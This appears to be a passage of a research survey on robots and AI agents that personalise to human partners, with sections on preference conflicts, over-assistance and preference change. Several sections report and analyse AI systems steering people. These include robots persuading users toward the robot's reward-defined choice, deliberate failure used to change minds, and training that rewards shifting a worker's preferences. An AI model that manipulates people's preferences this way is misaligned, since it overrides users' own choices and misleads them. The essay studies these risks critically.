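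Cuellar and colleagues had 32 people do seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. One version learned both the person's movements and their timing, one learned only movements, one learned only timing, and one learned neither. They compared the first round with the average of the last three. Learning people's movements significantly reduced the penalty for closeness, and learning their timing significantly reduced the penalty for time. Because the version that learned neither was otherwise the same system, this is better evidence for individual models than the cross-training experiment provides.

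Participants gave significantly higher rankings to the versions of the robot that learned their movements, and rated them better on fluency, improvement over time and staying out of the way. Cuellar and colleagues report no similar preference for versions that learned people's timing, although learning timing made the team more efficient. A factory that chose a robot by speed alone could therefore miss what its workers value most.

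The study's design favoured personalisation. The researchers told half the participants to secure the piece with their right hand and half with their left, and trained half to brush quickly and half slowly. An even split is the hardest case for a robot that treats everyone alike. If nine in ten workers naturally used their right hand, a robot that always assumed the right hand would seldom be in the way.

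RAPIDDS also learned habits and speeds, not preferences. Some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot working close by, which is a preference, but γ was the same for everyone. Cuellar and colleagues suggest learning γ in future. They also acknowledge that the system assumes people behave consistently, which may not hold when people are tired or reacting to the robot.

### Training with many partners

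Most of the evidence for the rival idea comes from Overcooked, the video game in which TALENTS learned to recognise its partners' strategies. Both players get the same points for every soup the team cooks and delivers.

The simplest way to train an agent for this game is *self-play*, in which it practises with copies of itself. The copies settle on conventions, such as always going round the kitchen clockwise, and the agent then does badly with a partner who goes the other way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues made the game a common test in 2019 and released recordings of people playing it, which later researchers have used to simulate human players.

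In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced *fictitious co-play*, which needs no human recordings. It trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at early, middle and late stages of training. A new agent then practises with all of them, so it meets partners with different conventions and levels of skill. In 2025, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues varied the kitchens instead. Their agent trained only by self-play, in many computer-generated layouts, yet became better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

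Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two approaches. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains a population of partners and then trains a new agent with them, using many kitchens in both stages. The agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating what its partner will do.

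The researchers recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two kitchens. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The agent trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play scored highest. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents came from methods that train separately in each kitchen.

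This agent learned to represent its partner's skill without being told about types of partner. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state alone whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the players it labelled "late" had on average reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the labels matched reported experience only loosely. The agent also adjusted its play to its partner's skill. In one situation, it could put an onion in a nearby pot that would still need another, or walk to a pot that needed only one more. It tended to use the nearby pot with a skilled partner, relying on them to fill it, and to complete the other pot with a weaker partner to make sure of one soup.

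Varied training can therefore lead an agent to model its partner rather than make such a model unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found that the model captured a partner's broad skill but not the finer details of that partner's intentions. The model also covers only the current game, so the agent adapts but does not personalise, as those terms were defined earlier.

Practice can also be varied without changing the kitchen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised practice partners for entering certain states, such as standing in a particular spot, which forced them to find other ways of doing the job. Forty people then played 60-second games with the resulting agent and several others. The new agent scored highest in all five kitchens, collided with people least often per delivery and got the highest ratings for fluency. The objective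 and subjective measures agreed here, perhaps because collisions waste time and annoy people.

The agent CooT combines parts of both ideas. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (*CooT*, 2026) trained it on recordings of agents that had each learned the best response to a different artificial partner. With a new partner, it uses their last five games together to decide what to do next. Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 and 40.5 for two agents trained with varied partners and 51.0 for one that simply imitated best responses. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner.

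This suggests that remembering a partner adds something to training on variety, although CooT also differed from the other agents in how it learned. Its average has a margin of ±9.5, so its lead over second place is uncertain. With artificial partners, it kept improving for about 15 games, so people may have stopped playing before it finished adapting. But its performance fell when the researchers let it keep more than five games in memory, which they attribute to outdated information about the partner. A robot with months of records about one worker could have the same problem.

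### Why the evidence doesn't settle the question

In Overcooked, both players know that soup earns points. In the assistance game's notation, θ is the same for everyone, and the agent is trained on it from the start. People differ in how they move around the kitchen and how well they play, but a change that delivers more soup is better for both players. Workers at our bench, however, prefer different heights. The box comes out smooth at either height, so if a robot learned only from the number of finished boxes, nothing in its training would favour the height its partner likes, however many partners it had trained with.

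CooT's artificial partners had private preferences. One, for example, disliked picking up dishes. CooT's natural response is to fetch the dishes itself, which satisfies this preference and also delivers more soup. Satisfying a preference about the height of a box does not raise the score in this way.

Designers could train a robot with partners who want different things and reward it for satisfying each of them. To do well, the robot would have to work out quickly what each partner wanted, so varied training would teach it to model individuals. Designers would then not have to choose between varied training and individual modelling, and the practical question would be how much the robot gains by remembering a person.

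Whether modelling the particular person helps depends on when that person reveals what the robot needs to know. Suppose a sanding robot can work out a worker's preferred height during the first box of each day. If they sand 40 boxes a day, a stored model can improve only the first. But the painting robot has to choose a tray before the person shows which hand they will use, so without memory of earlier rounds it would face the same uncertainty every time.

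None of the studies of individual models included a robot trained with a wide variety of partners. Nikolaidis and Shah compared two robots that both learned from the individual, Nemlekar and colleagues compared theirs with one that only reacted, and Cuellar and colleagues compared theirs with reduced versions of the same system. A fair test would have people with their own preferences work with three robots: one that uses the best single routine for everyone, one trained with varied partners that starts fresh each day, and one with the same training that also keeps a model of the user.

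### How large, long and realistic are the studies?

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed research published from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 records and kept 20 studies that involved real people and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Ten of these had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit people representative of the intended users. Most researchers collected feedback in computer simulations or mock-ups of the real setting. They measured satisfaction more often than any other psychological factor, while trust and perceived safety each appeared in only one study.

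Fant-Male and Pieters found similar weaknesses in research on personalised robots for manufacturing. Many studies did not test rigorously on a range of people, and most used table-mounted arms. The measures also varied, with some studies reporting business results such as cycle time, others human factors such as stress, and others technical results such as error rates. A robot that did well on one measure may therefore have done badly on another that the study didn't include.

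Neither review compares how long the studies lasted, but the experiments in this section gave people little time with each robot or agent.

| | People | Time with each robot or agent | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-training | 36 | Three training rounds, then the task | Virtual training, then a real arm |
| RAPIDDS | 32 | Seven rounds | Real arm, mock painting job |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 73 | One game of 200 steps | Video game |
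| State blocking | 40 | 60-second games | Video game |
| CooT | 36 | Eight games | Video game |

A short study can reasonably test an agent meant to work with strangers, but it provides little evidence about a user model, which should become more useful over weeks. Preferences can also change faster than researchers expect. In the cross-training experiment, 8 of the 36 people changed their preferred way of doing the task during training.

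The Overcooked studies are somewhat larger, partly because a video game is cheap to run and can't injure anyone. But a player who dislikes an agent's habits has to tolerate them for only a few minutes. The studies with real robot arms are closer to workshop conditions, though their participants may not resemble workshop workers. Those who tested RAPIDDS were 18 to 35 years old, with a median age of 22, so most had not had decades to form habits at a workbench.

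## What should the robot do when preferences conflict or change?

Even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants must still decide what to do when the person's way of working slows the team down, hurts the person or bothers someone else. It must also decide what to do when the person's preferences change.

### A better way to carry a table

A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. If the robot faces the door, its forward-facing sensor shows it the way. If it faces the room, they can still get the table out, but the robot can't see the exit properly. Someone who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the second way. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, argue that the robot should neither always follow this preference nor always resist it, because following it gives a worse result and resisting it may lose the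 person's trust.

Their robot instead estimates how willing this person is to change. Each way of carrying the table is a *mode*. When the robot and the person try to turn the table in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. In the model, the person then switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called the person's *adaptability*, and otherwise keeps their own. The robot starts by treating five values of α as equally likely (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person switches or doesn't.

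At the start, the robot therefore estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch. If the person refuses once, the probabilities of the five values become 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0%, and the estimated chance of a switch next time falls to 25%. After a second refusal, it falls to 17%.

Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on how much better its way is. In a later experiment, the better way earned 20 points and the worse way 15, and every extra step reduced the value of finishing by 10%. A robot that looks only one step ahead would expect 15 points for giving way immediately. If it insists once more, it gets 18 if the person switches and 13.5 if they don't. Insisting is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above one in three, so this robot would resist once and then give way. The actual robot plans further ahead but makes the same trade-off.

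The model also assumes that people react only to the last few steps. In a 30-person pilot with this memory set to one step, the person and the robot kept swapping directions in 23% of cases, like pedestrians dodging the same way in a narrow street. The robot mistook a person's return to their original direction for flexibility. With a memory of three steps, it could recognise that the person was insisting on that direction.

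Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people, who watched videos and clicked a button to choose each turn. All of them initially preferred the worse way of doing the task, which the researchers had encouraged by starting the table slightly turned towards it. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by cross-training, the role-swapping method described earlier. People who worked with the adaptive robot also found it more trustworthy than did people whose robot never gave way, though they were not significantly more satisfied. Their trust was no lower than that of the cross-training group, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

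*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) reports similar results with a real robot arm. In the study, 51 people used a joystick to steer the arm and clear two bottles off a table. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people chose the robot's bottle first in the last of three trials. With a robot that simply complied, only 2 of 17 changed bottles at any point. People trusted a robot that ignored their wishes less, but trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive and compliant robots.

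However, the researchers had asked each person which bottle they wanted first and then set the robot's reward function to favour the other one. More than half of the participants gave up their choice for a benefit that they couldn't see and that existed only in that function. If the function is wrong, a robot this persuasive will lead people to a worse result.

The robot's willingness to give way also affects what people do next. In another experiment, 43 people did the table task in two parts. Those who had kept to their own plan in the first part trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched in the second, because their plan had worked and they had become more confident in it. When 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, 79% of those who had refused to switch at the table also refused to give way in the hallway, and some explained that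 they expected the robot to move. People who trusted the robot more at the outset, or were less sure of themselves, were more likely to follow it. A robot like this therefore influences hesitant people most, whether or not their plan is worse.

### Saying what it wants

A robot can communicate by speaking as well as by pulling on the table. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added speech to the same task in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* and tested it online with 151 people. Without speech, 60% switched to the better way. When the robot could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did, and trust stayed at a comparable level.

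When the robot could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% of participants switched, which was not significantly more than without speech. The researchers could not show that the robot had kept people's trust, and some participants didn't believe it. Without "I think", 90% switched, again not a significant difference, and people remained sceptical.

Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with research on self-driving cars, where drivers liked explanations such as "There is an obstacle ahead". A driver can check that by looking. The table-carrying robot claimed to know best without mentioning its sensor, so people had nothing to check. A fairer test of explanation would have the robot say that it can't see the door from this side. The person could then disagree for a good reason, such as that they can see the door and are happy to call out directions.

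### Who hands out the work?

People can have preferences about who is in charge as well as about how to carry a table. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) studied preferences about who is in charge in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. In one condition the participant assigned all the tasks, in another they chose their own and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

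People preferred to let the robot assign the work, and it was also better at doing so, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like the shared arrangement best and full robot control least (Gombolay 2015). The researchers conclude that workers would rather be part of an efficient team than have a say in the schedule, if having that say makes them less efficient. In a longer account of the research, they also found that people who worked with a robot gave themselves a disproportionate share of the work, so their own assignments may not have served them especially well.

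This is a reason not to assume that everyone wants control. But the participants were assembling Lego for an experiment, and the schedule would not affect their next shift or their pay. They also gave up control over who did which task, and might not let a robot decide how they did their own tasks.

Whether the schedule should honour a worker's task preferences is harder to settle. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, examined these preferences alongside workload and awareness of what the team was doing. Gombolay (2017) describes a complex interplay between workload and task preferences, which a robot must balance for the team to work smoothly. For example, if a worker prefers building kits to fetching them and the robot assigns only building, the worker may spend half the morning waiting for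 parts. This honours one preference at the expense of another, since few people like standing idle while others work.

### When the choice is bad for the person

In the table task, the person's preference made the team's result worse. A preference can also harm the person who holds it. Suppose a worker is recovering from a shoulder injury, and their physiotherapist wants them to reach overhead a little every day. The worker asks the robot to do all the high sanding. The box will come out just as smooth and nobody else is affected, so the only reason against the request is the worker's recovery.

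The simplest rule is for the robot to do what the person asks. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the idea behind this rule, that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences. One of their objections is that a preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it. Someone who wants the robot to do the high sanding could be in pain, bored or afraid of another injury, and a good assistant would respond differently in each case.

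They also point out that people's values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Our worker may care about both finishing today's boxes and having full use of their arm next year, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A reward function has to contain such a rate, so the robot would act on one the worker never had. And the standard theory of rational choice describes how to pursue preferences consistently but gives no way to judge which preferences are acceptable, so it applies equally to a worker's preference for avoiding a dust mask and their preference for getting the sanding done.

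Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Under such a standard, a workshop robot might follow the worker's wishes about how to work, mention a risk they may have forgotten, and refuse only if someone could get hurt immediately.

Someone who favours preferences can reply that most of this already fits their view. On this view, the robot should satisfy the preferences the worker would have if they knew the facts and thought about them, and a worker who thought about next year might choose to do some of the reaching. This is attractive in theory, but the robot can't observe what the worker would want after reflection, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, an observer can't tell whether it misjudged the worker's preferences or overruled them.

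Another reply is that the worker can judge better. They can feel their shoulder and know how much today's work matters to them, while the robot is relying on advice a physiotherapist gave three weeks ago. Other people who help write the standard could also put their own interests first. An employer might agree to a rule about protecting shoulders and then use it to justify slowing a worker's robot or monitoring the worker's movements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant people to take part in the negotiation, but a worker who can be fired doesn't negotiate on equal terms with the company that owns the robot.

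This disagreement affects how designers write the robot's program. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes models of a person's comfort and physical limits that can enter a robot's controller as either constraints or costs. Suppose the robot is meant to ensure that a worker gets practice at reaching. A strong enough preference from the worker can outweigh that goal if it is written as a cost, but not if it is written as a constraint.

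A penalty in the robot's objective seems right for a harm that is slow, uncertain and falls on the person choosing. The robot can remind the worker of the exercises, offer to leave them one high face per box, and do the sanding if they still say no. Constraints suit harms that are immediate and that the worker can't reverse, such as an injury from a box about to slip onto their foot.

### Help that weakens the person

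The worker with the sore shoulder made a request, but a robot that learns their habits may take over the high sanding before they ask, and they may not notice how little they now do. Andriella and colleagues warn that such over-assistance can gradually erode a person's *autonomy*, their capacity and motivation to decide and act for themselves. They consider help justified when it makes a person more able to act, and problematic when it replaces their judgement or action.

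The usual measures can make this worse. If designers reward a robot for anticipating needs and reducing effort, a worker who has stopped raising their arm counts as a success. Andriella and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure people's skill, confidence and independence over time, as well as how the task went. At the bench, the robot could occasionally hold back to see whether the worker can still do the job alone. They also point out that a person who relies on a robot may suddenly be unable to cope when the robot is taken away.

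They describe *manipulation* as exploiting how people think and feel to steer them, mainly for the benefit of the system or its designers. It can happen without anyone intending it. A rehabilitation robot rewarded for keeping patients engaged might learn to skip the exercises patients dislike, which may be the ones they need. They argue that influence is acceptable if it furthers the user's goals, is open and allows the user to refuse. By this test, the adaptive table-carrying robot does well on refusal, because it gives way to people who hold out, but badly on openness, because it never gives its reason.

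The evidence for these risks varies a great deal.

| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Losing track of the work | Measured: Gombolay found that people became less aware of the situation as the robot became more autonomous |
| Following a robot's instructions | Measured: Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people followed a robot more readily than a tablet |
| Becoming dependent | Individual cases, such as a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal |
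| Losing skill or confidence | A prediction that draws on research into automation and AI in education |
| Manipulation | Studies have measured influence, but the point at which it becomes manipulation remains underexplored |
| Being treated as a profile instead of a person | A mainly conceptual argument, as Andriella and colleagues acknowledge |

The measured effects occur within a single session, but more serious ones, such as a worker losing the use of a shoulder, would take months to appear. A one-hour experiment is unlikely to detect lasting harm, so the lack of evidence for it is weak evidence that it is rare.

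### Two people and one robot

Suppose a robot holds a large box while three people sand different sides of it. Two prefer the box at a height of 90 centimetres and the third prefers 120. Each loses one point for every ten centimetres between the box's height and the one they prefer. A robot that minimises the total loss would hold the box at 90, where the third worker loses three points and the others lose none. A robot that protects whoever is worst off would hold it at 105, where each worker loses 1.5 points, for a total of 4.5.

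Using the total also assumes that ten centimetres matters equally to everyone. If it matters three times as much to the third worker, 90 loses nine points and 120 loses six, so the robot should choose 120. As an earlier section explained, the robot can't work out how strong a preference is from choices alone. It could ask the workers how much they mind, but then whoever claims to mind most would get the box at their preferred height.

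Designers of current systems mostly avoid the question by deciding in advance whose preferences the robot will use. The basic assistance game has only one human. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) keep separate notes on each user, and their agent uses the notes on whoever made the request. This works well for fetching a drink, but if two residents want the same mug in different cupboards, a robot that follows the latest request will keep moving it back and forth.

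Other robots adapt to a *primary user*, but their behavior also affects the other people in the home. Andriella and colleagues note that a robot moving through shared rooms may collect data about relatives and visitors who never agreed to it. The robot can also reveal the primary user's private information. For example, a person may want spoken reminders to take their medicine but not want a dinner guest to hear them.

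The scheduling robot in the Lego experiments came closer to weighing people against one another. Its algorithm tried to minimize the largest amount of work assigned to any team member, the same principle as holding the box at 105. It could do this because hours of work are easy to compare, unlike two people's feelings about the height of a box.

If the robot used the adaptability model to decide whom to ask to give way, it would choose the more flexible person. That would get the job done with the least argument, but the flexible person would lose every time, and the other would learn that holding out works, as participants in the hallway experiment did.

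That experiment also suggests a better option, which is to settle the conflict with a shared rule, so that nobody has to estimate who cares more. Of the people who followed the robot with the table but not in the hallway, 29% said they had stood their ground because they were on the correct side and people should walk on the right. In a workshop, people could take turns, or whoever is sanding the most difficult face could choose the height. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is strongest in cases like this, where the robot can't follow "the user's preference" because the users disagree. The workers should agree on the rule before the robot arrives, because afterwards its default setting will favour someone.

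### When a person changes their mind

One person's preferences can conflict too, if what they want in March differs from what they wanted in January. Liang and colleagues built an agent to keep up with such changes. It stores what it learns about a user as short written notes. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks the user before acting. If it gets something wrong, the user corrects it and it rewrites the note.

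In their example, Kate tells the agent on the first day that her favourite drink is Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, and when the agent brings Coke, she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it correctly applies this rule and brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. Her preference for tea when sleepy was there all along, while her switch to coffee is a real change. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would miss both, because it has no doubt about which drink to bring.

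The researchers tested the agent on household requests from 40 users simulated by a language model. After the agent learned each user's preferences, the researchers replaced those preferences with new ones and let it learn again. The table shows how often four versions of the agent fetched or placed the right thing in tests without further feedback.

| | Before the change | After the change and relearning |
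|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse than one that remembered nothing. It stopped asking because it was confident in its notes, even though they were wrong. It did better in a separate shopping task, succeeding 56% of the time after the change, compared with 27% for the agent without memory and 70% for the version that also accepted corrections. In the household task, asking added little to the final score once the agent could accept corrections, but it did prevent mistakes early on, before the agent had learned anything.

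Liang and colleagues also prove that, if each correction reveals the right action, an agent that updates after its first error needs to make only about one mistake each time a preference changes. Real corrections are less clear, because a worker who pushes the box down may have changed their mind for good or may just want to reach an awkward edge. The simulated users also answered every question and corrected every mistake, but a real person may accept the wrong drink because explaining is too much trouble.

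### When the robot changes their mind

The simulated users' preferences changed because the researchers replaced them, but a robot that works beside someone every day can itself change that person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by replacing the assistance game's fixed θ with a reward function that can change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. The paper shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

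Suppose a worker likes the box at 90 centimetres, but the robot's arm can't hold it lower than 100. If the robot holds it at 100, the worker loses one point per face indefinitely. If the robot holds it at 120 for a week, the worker loses three points per face that week but gets used to standing up straight, and likes 120 from then on. The table shows the total loss over ten weeks, counting one face per week.

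| | Box stays at 100 | Box goes up to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| By what the worker wants each week | 10 | 3 |
| By the earlier preference, 90 | 10 | 30 |
| By the later preference, 120 | 20 | 0 |

A robot that plans ten weeks ahead to satisfy whatever preference the worker has each week will raise the box. It doesn't need a goal of changing the worker, because a worker who likes 120 is easier to please. The result would be a disaster by the worker's January standards and an improvement by their March standards, and a satisfaction survey in March would record only the second opinion.

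Making the robot plan less far ahead helps in this case. Over one or two weeks, raising the box does worse than leaving it alone, so a robot that plans only that far ahead doesn't try to change the worker's preference. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the planning horizon can partly reduce unwanted influence. But a robot that looks only two weeks ahead also has no reason to let someone struggle with shoulder exercises that will pay off after two months.

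"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and concludes that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. A rule that let the robot act only in ways acceptable under both the earlier and the later preference would keep the box at 100, but it would also stop a robot from introducing a worker to a technique they dislike at first and would later be glad to have learned.

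Teaching often works by changing what people want, so a ban on influence would rule out some of the most useful things a robot teammate could do. Nikolaidis and colleagues have built a robot that influences people on purpose. Its model assumes that people may revise their reward functions after seeing what happens, and the robot may fail deliberately to show someone that their plan doesn't work. This could be good teaching if the plan really doesn't work and the person later learns what the robot was doing. It becomes manipulation if the plan would have worked, or if the designers simply want the person to accept whatever is easiest for the robot arm.

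At the bench, the robot could ask the worker before the change instead of judging by either preference afterwards. It could say that it can't hold the box lower than 100, that some people get used to 120 within a week, and that it will go back to 100 if the worker doesn't like it. The worker decides in January, knowing their preference may change. The robot should also record that it suggested the new height, so nobody later mistakes the worker's acceptance of 120 for evidence of what they would have chosen on their own.
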